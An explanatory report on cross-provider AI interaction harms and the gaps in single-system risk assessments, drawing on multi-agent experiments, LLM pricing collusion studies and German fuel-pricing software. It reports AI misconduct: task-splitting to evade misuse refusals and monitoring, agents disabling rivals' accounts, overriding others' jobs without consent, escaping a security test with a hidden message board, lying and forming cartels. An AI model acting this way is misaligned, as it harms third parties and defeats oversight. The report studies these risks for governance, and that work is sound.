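# Why risk assessments of single AI models and products leave interaction harms without an owner

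## Who must assess AI risk, and what an interaction harm is

An AI risk assessment is a structured attempt to find out what harm an AI model or product could do, how likely that harm is, and whether it is acceptable. Laws and company policies now require such assessments. Each one covers a single model, system, platform or company. But some harms arise only when AI systems from different organisations interact, and people disagree about whether anyone has a duty to look for them.

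Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to order medicines, and a wholesaler uses another company's agent to divide its stock among customers. Both agents have passed their tests. When stock runs short, the wholesaler's agent gives every customer the same percentage of what it ordered. The chain's agent keeps the shelves full, and after a short delivery it orders more, so that the same percentage of a bigger order will cover the need.

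Now one medicine becomes scarce. The wholesaler has 120 boxes a week, the chain needs 100, and a small independent pharmacy needs 50. In the first week each customer gets 80 per cent of its order, so the chain receives 80 boxes and the small pharmacy receives 40. The chain's agent then orders 125 boxes, because 80 per cent of 125 is 100. But the larger order lowers everybody's percentage, so the agent keeps raising its order week by week towards 250 boxes. At that level the chain receives its full 100 boxes and the small pharmacy receives only 20 of the 50 it needs, so some of its patients go home without their medicine.

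The ordering agent would have done no harm if it had dealt with a clerk who capped orders at last year's sales, and the wholesaler's agent would have shared the stock fairly if customers had ordered only what they needed. The harm came from pairing the two agents, which raises the question of whose job it was to foresee it.

### One supply chain, several companies

A model is the trained network itself, such as a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build it into their own products. A system is a model plus the software that makes it usable for some purpose, and a product or service is the system as customers buy it. A platform is a service, such as an online marketplace, where many outside parties meet on the operator's terms.

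An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with tools over several steps, with limited human direction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model plans. The harness is the software that runs the loop of planning, acting and observing by turning the model's output into actions and feeding the results back. The scaffold gives the model its tools, memory and access to outside services.

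Different companies can supply these parts. In the pharmacy example, a model developer trains a general-purpose model, a software firm adds a harness and a scaffold and sells the result as an ordering agent, and the pharmacy chain connects the agent to its stock records and sets a budget. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, names these roles. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Here the model developer is the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the system. A deployer, here the pharmacy chain, uses an AI system in a professional capacity. The wholesaler is the deployer in a second supply chain, which may begin with the same model. Five or six organisations therefore helped build or deploy the two agents, and each knows only its own side, except a model developer that supplies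 both.

Until recently, engineers had to write custom code to connect each pair of agents. Shared protocols, or common rules for exchanging messages, remove much of that work. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes the two main ones. The Model Context Protocol connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, or A2A, lets independent agents communicate with each other. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version came out in March 2026. An agent's operator publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another company's agent reads the card and hands over a task without a human arranging it.

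How much of this already happens is less certain. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists more than 150 backers and live use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones, but the foundation hosts the protocol and has an interest in promoting it. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose. They also found that some contact is less deliberate. Colleagues' agents can interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Consumers' personal agents have also started using companies' customer services, so a company can become involved in such an interaction without having decided to.

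### What counts as an interaction harm

An interaction harm is harm that arises when two or more AI systems act on each other or on the same surroundings, and that none of them would cause alone. The last condition excludes defects in a single system. If an agent leaks a customer's file to anyone who asks, the leak is a defect in that agent, even when another agent asks for the file. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of the subject, applies a similar test and leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system.

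An interaction harm can be predictable from the rules of the individual agents. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, study "emergent" behaviour, which they define as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its single components. The pharmacy case is simpler. Anyone with both agents' rules could have calculated the 250 boxes by hand, but nobody had both.

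Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of interacting agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. For example, two self-driving cars may both aim to clear the road for an ambulance but block it if one follows an American rule and pulls to the right while the other follows an Indian rule and pulls to the left. The survey's contributors reproduced this failure with two language models.

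Conflict arises where goals differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another, which economists call an outcome off the Pareto frontier. The classic example is fishing fleets that empty a lake. A smaller example from their survey is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If everyone's assistant did this, restaurants would be fully booked but half empty.

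Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as when sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. Lawyers usually look for secrecy and an intention to collude. Pricing software makes both harder to find, because a program that learns from experience may settle on high prices because they are profitable, even if no developer intended this and the sellers exchanged no messages. Hammond and colleagues note that existing law may not cover such cases.

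Hammond and colleagues treat correlated failure as a risk factor, a condition that makes failures likelier, rather than as a fourth kind of failure. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so many agents run on the same handful and share those models' weaknesses. This can matter even when the agents exchange nothing. Suppose the wholesaler relies on its agent to catch mistakes in incoming orders, but that agent and the one placing the order run on the same model, which misreads a certain package size. The order is wrong, and the wholesaler's agent misses the mistake. Each company would record one small error, but neither company's records would show that they had lost an independent check.

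The pharmacy example fits none of the three kinds well. The agents did not cooperate, and every box reached somebody, so the chain gained exactly what the small pharmacy lost. The example comes closest to another of the survey's risk factors, "destabilising dynamics", in which systems that adapt to each other form a feedback loop. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until the price of a biology textbook reached $24 million. A classification built on the agents' goals helps find causes, but it can leave out people who have no agent in the deal, such as the small pharmacy's patients. The definition of interaction harm therefore starts from the harm.

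### Agents with one owner, and agents without

Many companies will run several agents of their own. A personnel agent that processes a new employee, for example, has to deal with the agent that grants computer access and the one that sets up payroll. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) studied such teams in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* and warn that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe, because errors cascade, messages lose information, and agents reinforce each other's mistakes. These can be interaction harms in the full sense, but they have an owner, because one organisation configures every agent in the team, can run them all together before use, and can switch them off.

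Cross-provider cases involve systems that different organisations supply or run. A company that buys its personnel agent from one supplier and its payroll agent from another runs both agents, so it can test them together even if neither supplier did. When different organisations run the agents, no one controls both and can test them in this way. A contract or a marketplace's terms may bind the organisations, but on the open internet there may be nothing that binds them.

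### Foreseeing a harm, reducing it and paying for it

The word "responsible" covers at least three duties. The first is to identify a risk before anyone gets hurt, which in the pharmacy case would mean working out that the orders would climb. The second is to reduce the risk, for example by capping orders. The third is to pay for the damage afterwards. A party can have one duty without the others. A regulator could require every wholesaler to cap orders without asking any of them to study ordering agents, and a court could award damages against a company that never had to write an assessment.

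The cases that follow mainly concern the first duty. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, divides this work into three steps: identifying what could happen, analysing how likely and how serious it would be, and evaluating whether that is acceptable. A risk must be identified before anyone can analyse or evaluate it, so the most basic gap is a harm that no one was assigned to identify.

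That gap can extend to the third duty. Liability often requires that someone failed to take reasonable care, and Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user of an agent should have expected a harm, both may escape liability. Joint and several liability lets a victim claim the whole sum from any one of several liable parties, but it doesn't help if no party is liable. If every company could reasonably consider only its own agent, the patients might have nobody to sue.

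Philosophers have studied this problem as the "responsibility gap". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of humans and robot swarms, uses Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's classification of four such gaps. Three concern missing blame or missing explanations after a harm. The fourth, the active responsibility gap, arises beforehand, when no human is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Interaction between agents makes all four gaps harder to close. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another's behaviour.

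### Three questions for every regime

Three questions apply to any law, policy or proposal on AI risk: whom it tells to look for interaction harms, who can see those harms, and who can act on them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, similarly divide responsibility into obligation, capability and causal influence. The last two questions are separate here because, when a harm arises between companies, the party that can see it is often not the one that can act on it.

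In the pharmacy case, nobody is required to examine the combination of agents, and nobody can see all of it. The chain knows only its own orders and deliveries. The wholesaler knows everyone's orders but not why one customer's keep growing. The small pharmacy sees an empty shelf but doesn't know why it is empty. Shared protocols do little to change this. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that A2A treats the agent on the other end as opaque: a client gets the agent's card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Companies have good reasons to keep those private, but as a result neither side can check how the other's agent will respond to its own.

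The wholesaler could cap orders, and the chain could stop its agent from inflating them. But the chain would lose stock by doing so, and would lose more if rival chains' agents kept inflating theirs.

### Why rules name one unit and one duty-holder

A rule on risk assessment must specify what the assessment covers (the unit of assessment) and who must carry it out (the duty-holder). If a rule required everybody to consider everything, a regulator could not tell who had broken it. Almost any workable choice leaves something outside the unit, and there is a good case for making a single firm the duty-holder and its own product the unit.

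In three rounds in late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible different groups are for addressing 24 AI risks. Governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) and developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, while members of the public affected by AI received 2 to 3 for most. The experts' main argument for holding developers responsible was that they make the design choices, so one safeguard in a model can lower many risks in everything built on it. This argument is strong for dangers that lie in the model, such as help with cyberattacks, but weaker for a harm that arises when two designs interact, even though each is reasonable.

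Assessing a single system is also more feasible, because a provider can test its own system as often as it likes. An ecosystem-level assessment, which examines how AI systems from many organisations behave together, has to deal with far more combinations. 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs, not counting groups of three or new versions. Hammond and colleagues add that developers would have to test together while protecting commercial secrets, and that researchers are still working out which chains of events such tests should look for.

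A duty is also easier to enforce when it falls on a single company. A regulator can demand a document from that company by a certain date, check it, and fine the company if the document is missing or careless. When a whole industry shares a duty, each firm is tempted to wait for the others to act, much as bystanders do at an accident. Competition makes the waiting worse because, as Saeri and colleagues argue, a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone benefits.

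All of this assumes that the duty-holder can prevent the harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) formally models this condition with three factories whose combined decisions can kill the fish. A company counts as responsible for the fish dying if, at some point beforehand, it had a strategy that would have saved them whatever the others did. There is a gap if the fish can die without any company being responsible. Putting the second and third factories under one company closes the gap, but putting the first and second under one company doesn't, because that company still cannot always prevent the harm. So it matters which party a rule picks, because the small pharmacy could assess its wholesaler's agent flawlessly and still receive 20 boxes.

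## Experiments: models that pass alone and cause harm together

The pharmacy agents are invented, but since 2024 researchers have run real models together and compared the outcome with what one model does alone. An early demonstration involved a user with bad intentions. Developers usually check whether their own model will help with something harmful, and the most capable models refuse. Weaker models that anyone can download often don't refuse, but they lack the skill to do much damage, so both kinds can pass a misuse test.

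*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows how a person can cause harm by splitting a job between a strong model and a weak one. The person gives the difficult but harmless part to the strong model and the easy but harmful part to the weak one, so the strong model never receives a request that it ought to refuse. One experiment tested whether models could produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B each succeeded alone in at most about 3 per cent of the 300 cases, but together they succeeded in 43 per cent.

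The word "safe" in the paper's title fits some of the models better than others. Mistral 7B, another open model, succeeded in 24 per cent of cases alone and in 50 per cent with Claude's help. The figures for Mixtral, its larger relative, were 25 and 31 per cent, so the combination added little. Claude also wrote the problems and GPT-4 marked the answers, because experts would have cost too much, but careless marking can't explain a jump from 3 to 43 per cent. This is a borderline case of interaction harm, since a person carried the text from one model to the other, but it belongs here because a misuse test of either model would have missed it.

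Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose as either model became more capable, and they expected the problem to grow. Newer models have since been used in a real attack. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group divided the work into harmless-looking pieces for separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the pieces as parts of one attack, even though every agent ran on Anthropic's own model. If the group had spread the work over several providers, no single company would have had all the pieces.

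### Agents that serve different people

Harm can also arise when every user has an ordinary request. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several people need the same scarce thing. Researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs, urgent patients call a clinic whose calendar is full, programmers try to get bug fixes into a product before a deadline, and friends order food or book a trip together. They chose requests that current models can handle one at a time, so that poor results would point to coordination rather than a lack of skill. They compared a single agent that served everybody (the coordinator) with a team of agents, one per person, that could exchange messages.

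| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |
| Bug fixes: value released, as a share of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
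| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |

The teams failed in different ways. In the computing scenarios, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models were more forceful, often stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so the group's total is an unreliable measure of harm.

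In the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed. Among cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team missed that patient's deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent. Messages didn't help there either, and Opus 5 teams did better without them. In the food and travel scenarios, timing mattered more. When one person made a specific request, such as an early meal because of a medicine, the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The message nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs.

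Simple fixes worked well. Paliskara and colleagues told every clinic agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to use information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then succeeded in 95 per cent of cases, a higher rate than the coordinator achieved. For group orders, a software check blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With this check, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed now succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were run again without it. But only someone who runs the clinic or the ordering platform can enforce such rules, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared spaces may have no such party.

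The comparison also uses a demanding benchmark, because a pharmacy chain and its small rival would never hand their orders to one common agent. Part of the gap therefore comes from their having separate interests. This objection is weaker in the clinic, where a missed deadline harms a patient whatever the benchmark.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a sharper conflict between three copies of one model on a shared server. Researchers told each copy to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. No copy knew about the others at first. Each instruction would have been harmless alone, but the agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' programs. In 120 runs per model, 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended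 by force or never settled.

### Teams with one owner

Several experiments concern teams of agents that work for a single organisation. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks that raised an ethical problem to single agents and to teams running on the same model. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the client's business goals better but departed further from the conduct that Anthropic trains its models to follow. Human raters scored the consulting proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing which came from teams. The teams' proposals scored 0.38 and the single agents' scored 0.72.

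Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In their main experiment, a manager agent divided a programming job among eight coding agents. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500, the average would be $1,445. The researchers could therefore tell from the finished program which goal the agents had sacrificed.

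With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an operator can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent. A reassuring team test on one task also doesn't show that the team will behave well on another.

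Srinivasan and colleagues' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for each bystander leaving a problem to the others. They used another model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, agents in teams did all three less often, and the difference statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the safety gap. In the news task, the link was clear for only one model. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and having the manager write down the safety requirements helped most. Mutual review and a group chat didn't help reliably.

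This is only indirect evidence about cross-provider harm, because all nine agents ran on the same model, shared a goal and worked for one operator, who could appoint a safety lead. But work is divided in a similar way across companies. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes agents that break a request into parts and pass them to specialised agents, often built by different companies. Agents that check less because someone else is responsible for the whole task could do the same in these systems, with no common manager to correct them. Contracts and each company's own checks might also make them more careful, and experiments with one operator can't show which effect is stronger.

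### What a test for collusion can miss

Pricing experiments provide more direct evidence, because researchers have put models from competing providers into the same market. A developer might also hope to measure a tendency to collude in its own model, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists this among the tendencies to consider.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models set prices for four competing firms over 200 rounds. The models saw past prices and their own sales but could not communicate. Each unit costs 1.00 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.33 and a profit of 0.08 per firm, while a perfect cartel would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20. A cartel is hard to keep up, because a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves them with 0.08. Lee measured collusion as the share of the extra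 cartel profit that the firms actually obtained:

collusion = (average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

When all four firms used the same model, Claude obtained 79 per cent of the extra profit, Gemini 72 and DeepSeek 24. GPT obtained none, but only because its prices rose so high that customers stopped buying. If each developer tested its model against copies of itself, DeepSeek would look like a mild risk and Gemini a serious one.

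In mixed markets the models affected each other. No market settled when at least two of its four firms used GPT. Gemini opened with high prices, and markets that included it were more collusive than the single-model markets they combined. Its rivals priced a few cents below it, and once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. DeepSeek collected the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. So the firm whose model pushes prices up may not be the firm that gains the most, and a regulator that looked only for the biggest profit would pick the wrong one.

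On average, though, mixed markets were no more collusive than single-model ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the open model DeepSeek-R1, found that mixing can even reduce collusion. Two sellers whose agents aimed at long-run profit charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one agent aimed at short-term profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data on its rival's prices. With five sellers it was 3 per cent. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one left the markup at 21 per cent, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

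In these experiments, the agent's instructions set its planning horizon, and its access determined how much data it had. The deployer usually chooses both, so the same model can collude in one shop and compete in another. A score from the developer's own tests may therefore overstate or understate the risk in either shop.

### Why safe parts don't prove a safe whole

The pharmacy example shows where the inference breaks down. Each agent passes a test in which its partner's behaviour is fixed. Once they are connected, an order of *q* boxes from the chain leads the wholesaler to fill a fraction 120/(*q* + 50) of every order. The chain's agent divides the 100 boxes it needs by that fraction, so its next order is

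100 × (*q* + 50)/120 = (5/6)*q* + 41⅔

Under this rule, the order moves one-sixth of the remaining distance towards 250 boxes each week. Neither agent's own rule contains the number 250. A test shows how an agent responds to inputs the tester chose, but in use the inputs come from another agent that is responding to it.

Even 50 agents form 1,225 pairs (50 × 49/2) and 19,600 groups of three (50 × 49 × 48/6). No provider needs to test them all, since only 49 pairs include its own agent, but testing just those would still take a lot of computation. One pass through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios, with teams of Opus 5 agents, used about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments in which AI use is metered. At that rate, one pass with each of the 49 partners would take about 167 billion tokens, and each partner would need retesting after every update. Lee's study covered only 11 of the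 35 possible mixes, even though its market was far simpler, with four models and four firms.

The counting argument is limited because many agents run on the same few models, and engineers routinely test a sample of cases instead of all of them. A sample works if similar partners produce similar results. But Lee found that a single model could set the price level or stop the market from settling, so leaving that model out of the sample would change the result. Partners on the same model also differ in their instructions, tools and data.

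### From the laboratory to deployed systems

All of these results except the espionage case come from simulations, and the researchers designed many of the tasks to provoke failures. The sepsis program could not meet both its goals. Language models helped write every scenario in *Worse Together*, and Lee used each provider's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often deployed agents will cause harm. They are better evidence that models can fail together at work they handle acceptably alone.

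Some of the failures also depend heavily on the model. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task. They found no general gap with OpenAI's models, though one of those scored poorly even when working alone. Srinivasan and colleagues later measured their largest gap with a more capable model, so progress may not remove the problem by itself.

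There are signs of similar behaviour outside planned experiments. Anthropic based its rewriting test on behaviour it had seen in real deployment. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that broke out of a security test in 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents set up a hidden message board, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for that test. All the agents were OpenAI's own, so the incident is better evidence that agents influence each other than it is for any claim about agents from different providers. Anthropic expects agents in real deployment to vary more than its copies of Claude did, which could make failures caused by conformity rarer and mismatches more common.

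Better tests by a single developer could have caught much of this harm. The fight over the shared server involved only copies of one model, as did the teams in *Worse Together*. Tests with simulated rivals can also reveal such problems. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude lied to others and formed illegal cartels. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared after Anthropic removed certain business and anti-exploitation training from Opus 4.8. In that case, Anthropic could find and fix the problem without another company's help.

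Testing a mixed market requires rivals' models, but Lee, an academic working alone, used four providers' public services, and a large developer could do the same. Public services don't give a developer the private set-up of a partner's agent, or a partner that doesn't exist yet, which is one reason for proposals to test agents in joint environments. In the combination that Jones and colleagues studied, the strong model had only answered innocent requests. Even after a perfect test, its developer would have to either make the model refuse more such requests, which would make it less useful to honest users, or accept the risk.

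Developers have published few tests of these kinds. In August 2026, Anderson looked at system cards, the reports developers publish about their models' tests, and found that the only multi-agent evaluations were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Opus 5.

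## Fuel-pricing software in Germany: higher prices with no faulty system

The pricing experiments ran in simulated markets, but a real market shows signs of the same effect. Around 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that learns from sales data and sets prices automatically. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, estimated that profit margins rose by about 38 per cent where two neighbouring stations both used such software, and found no clear change where only one did. They knew of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software company had acted against competition.

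### Finding out who used the software

Software companies reveal little about how their programs work, but the Danish company a2i Systems has published an outline. In a repeating cycle, its program collects the station's own prices and sales, competitors' prices, traffic and weather. A neural network, which learns patterns from examples, estimates how these affect results such as sales or profit. The program then sets the price that best serves the owner's goal. Owners can change that goal, but one supplier says that 80 to 90 per cent keep the default settings.

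The suppliers also keep their customer lists secret, so Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations had adopted the software. They used minute-by-minute prices from 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018 and looked for lasting shifts in three aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it followed a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. They counted 3,323 adopters, and more than half of the shifts occurred in the spring or summer of 2017, when the software reportedly became widely available in Germany.

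Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, but conditions at a single station are unlikely to be the reason it does so.

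The margin here is the pump price minus taxes and the regional wholesale price. It averaged about 8 cents a litre. The ranges below are based on the standard errors that Assad and colleagues report.

| Stations in the postcode area | Change in average margin, cents per litre | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Two stations, one adopted | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
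| Two stations, both adopted | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

With sales tax, pump prices in the last group rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. In the first six months after both stations adopted the software, the estimated increase was 0.6 cents, which was not statistically significant. It grew to 1.2 cents in the next six months and 3.9 cents after a year.

The headline percentage differs between accounts of the study. Hammond and colleagues quote 28 per cent from the first version, which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) released under the same title. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four economists, summarised the version accepted by a journal, which used partly different habits to identify adopters and put the average effect of adoption at about 15 per cent. In markets with two or three stations, the increase was almost 40 per cent when all of them adopted.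 A notice for a later talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30 per cent for such markets. The pattern stayed the same throughout, and in the final article Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) again found that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

### How prices stay high without a message

Suppose two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 12 cents a litre, so each earns €600 a day. If one station cuts its price by 2 cents, it sells 8,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents and earns €800 a day until its rival matches the cut. Both stations then sell 5,000 litres a day at the 10-cent margin, and each earns €500.

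The cut therefore raises profit only until the rival reacts. If the rival takes a whole day, the first station gains €200. If the stations are open 14 hours a day and the rival reacts within five minutes, the gain is about €1, and the first station then loses €100 a day until prices recover. A program can learn this from its own results, by trying a cut, recording a lower profit and making fewer cuts. The program across the road learns the same. Neither program needs to message the other or have instructions to keep prices high.

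This better explains how a high price lasts than how it arises. Harrington (2024) notes, however, that petrol prices can move in cycles, rising sharply and then falling gradually. If stations stop undercutting each other during the fall, the average price goes up even if nobody coordinates the rise.

Assad and colleagues found behaviour that fits this explanation. Where both stations had adopted the software, the chance that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar increase for price rises. In markets without the software, the usually more expensive station undercut the cheaper one on about 10 per cent of days, but this almost stopped where both had adopted. Some of the faster matching results from the method, because quick reactions helped to identify adopters. But that can't explain why stations responded faster only to cuts, or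 why the effect grew over time.

Computer simulations show that programs can learn such strategies, though perhaps too slowly to explain the German result. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that an influential earlier simulation needed about a million rounds, which would take more than a century at one round per hour. Frick's more advanced programs needed about 50,000 rounds, or six years, and in 36 per cent of cases they learned to make price cuts unprofitable by punishing them. Assad and colleagues suggest that a round may last only minutes, and that suppliers may train programs on past data first. They also acknowledge a gap in their explanation, because a2i's outline doesn't mention experimenting with prices and, in theory, a program that only picks its best immediate reply to rivals can't learn to collude. They think fast reactions to public prices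 might be enough if the program plans several prices ahead.

Language models don't have to learn pricing from scratch. Keppo and colleagues found that two identical GPT-5-mini agents, told to value long-run profit, charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price, over twice the markup of the DeepSeek-R1 agents. In a typical run that paired a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one, prices settled within 445 rounds, or less than three weeks at one round per hour. The agents responded to a plain instruction to avoid collusion, so their operators have a remedy that isn't available with older learning programs.

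### Why a test of one program looks reassuring

Suppose a software supplier had to assess its program before selling it to a German station. If it tested the program at a station with no nearby competitor, it would see no clear rise in the average margin. It might even report a benefit, because the highest prices at such stations fell by about 1.2 cents a litre. If it tested the program against a rival whose staff set prices by hand, it would again see no clear rise, and the program would quickly match the rival's price cuts, which looks like healthy competition.

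A six-month trial could miss the problem even if it used two copies of the program. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts. Such a test could catch a dangerous rule already in the code, but it would be less reliable for a program that keeps learning after it is sold. It would also have to distinguish punishment from ordinary price matching.

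### Doubts about the German result

The most serious weakness is that nobody outside the companies knows which stations used the software. Harrington writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's program, and a trade magazine advertised it in 2017. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany. Other suppliers could have sold the stations pricing software, so a2i's denial doesn't refute the result. However, the link between the shifts in pricing and any particular program remains unproven.

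The number of relevant markets is also small. Of nearly 1,300 areas with two stations, Assad and colleagues classified both stations as adopters in only about 100. In about 30 of these, both stations' pricing habits changed in the same month, which might mean that one was reacting to the other, but excluding these areas did not change the results. If the classification missed some adopters, the true effect would be larger than the estimate. A brand might also have changed its whole pricing policy when it introduced the software, and the method could not fully separate the two effects. But a general policy change should also have raised margins at stations with no competitor in their area, and they found no clear sign of that.

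Software can also raise prices without collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple programs can do so even when every firm is competing normally, because a firm that knows its rival will react automatically has less reason to cut its own price. Assad and colleagues tested one prediction of this theory in Germany, that prices should rise when only one firm has the faster technology, and found no such rise. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that care only about immediate profit and cannot punish each other. Their prices still reach collusive levels from time to time, so an outsider can't infer collusion from high prices alone.

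People may also limit how much pricing software raises prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could choose whether to let a program set their prices. They often overruled it or undercut its prices, and they used it less over time, so there was little evidence that it helped them collude.

*Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader* (Friberg, 2024), a report for the Swedish Competition Authority, provides a partial check on the German findings with better data. The authority had ordered the fuel chains to supply the exact dates on which stations switched on learning software. Margins at these stations were slightly lower than at similar ones. But there were only a handful of them, all in one chain, and the software was new, so Friberg could not observe two such programs competing over a long period. In Germany,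 margins clearly rose only in that situation.

### What competition law covers

EU competition law prohibits companies from agreeing to restrict competition and from engaging in "concerted practices", in which they knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. But a company may watch its rivals' prices and adapt to them on its own. Two station owners who agree by telephone to charge the same price break the law, but there may be no violation if each independently buys a program and the two programs arrive at that price. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most countries, a company's independent decision to adopt pricing software would not break the law, even if tacit collusion follows.

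This rule exists because high prices can have innocent causes, and a court can't order a station owner to forget what the station across the road charges. Communication is easier to prove. Some economists think this reasoning is weaker for software, because the pricing rule that produces the high price is written in code, where an authority could find and prohibit it. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, proposed two possible reforms if evidence of harm emerged. Companies that had broken competition law might have to prove that their software had not contributed to the harm, and software suppliers might share liability.

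The law can already apply to some conduct short of an open agreement. In Sweden, fuel chains published their list prices each morning, and two chains followed the market leader within about an hour. The Swedish Competition Authority examined this as possible unlawful coordination. Fisher (2025) describes United States lawsuits over rents, hotel rooms and health insurance payments, alleging that competitors gave private data to one software company, the hub of the arrangement, and accepted the prices it recommended.

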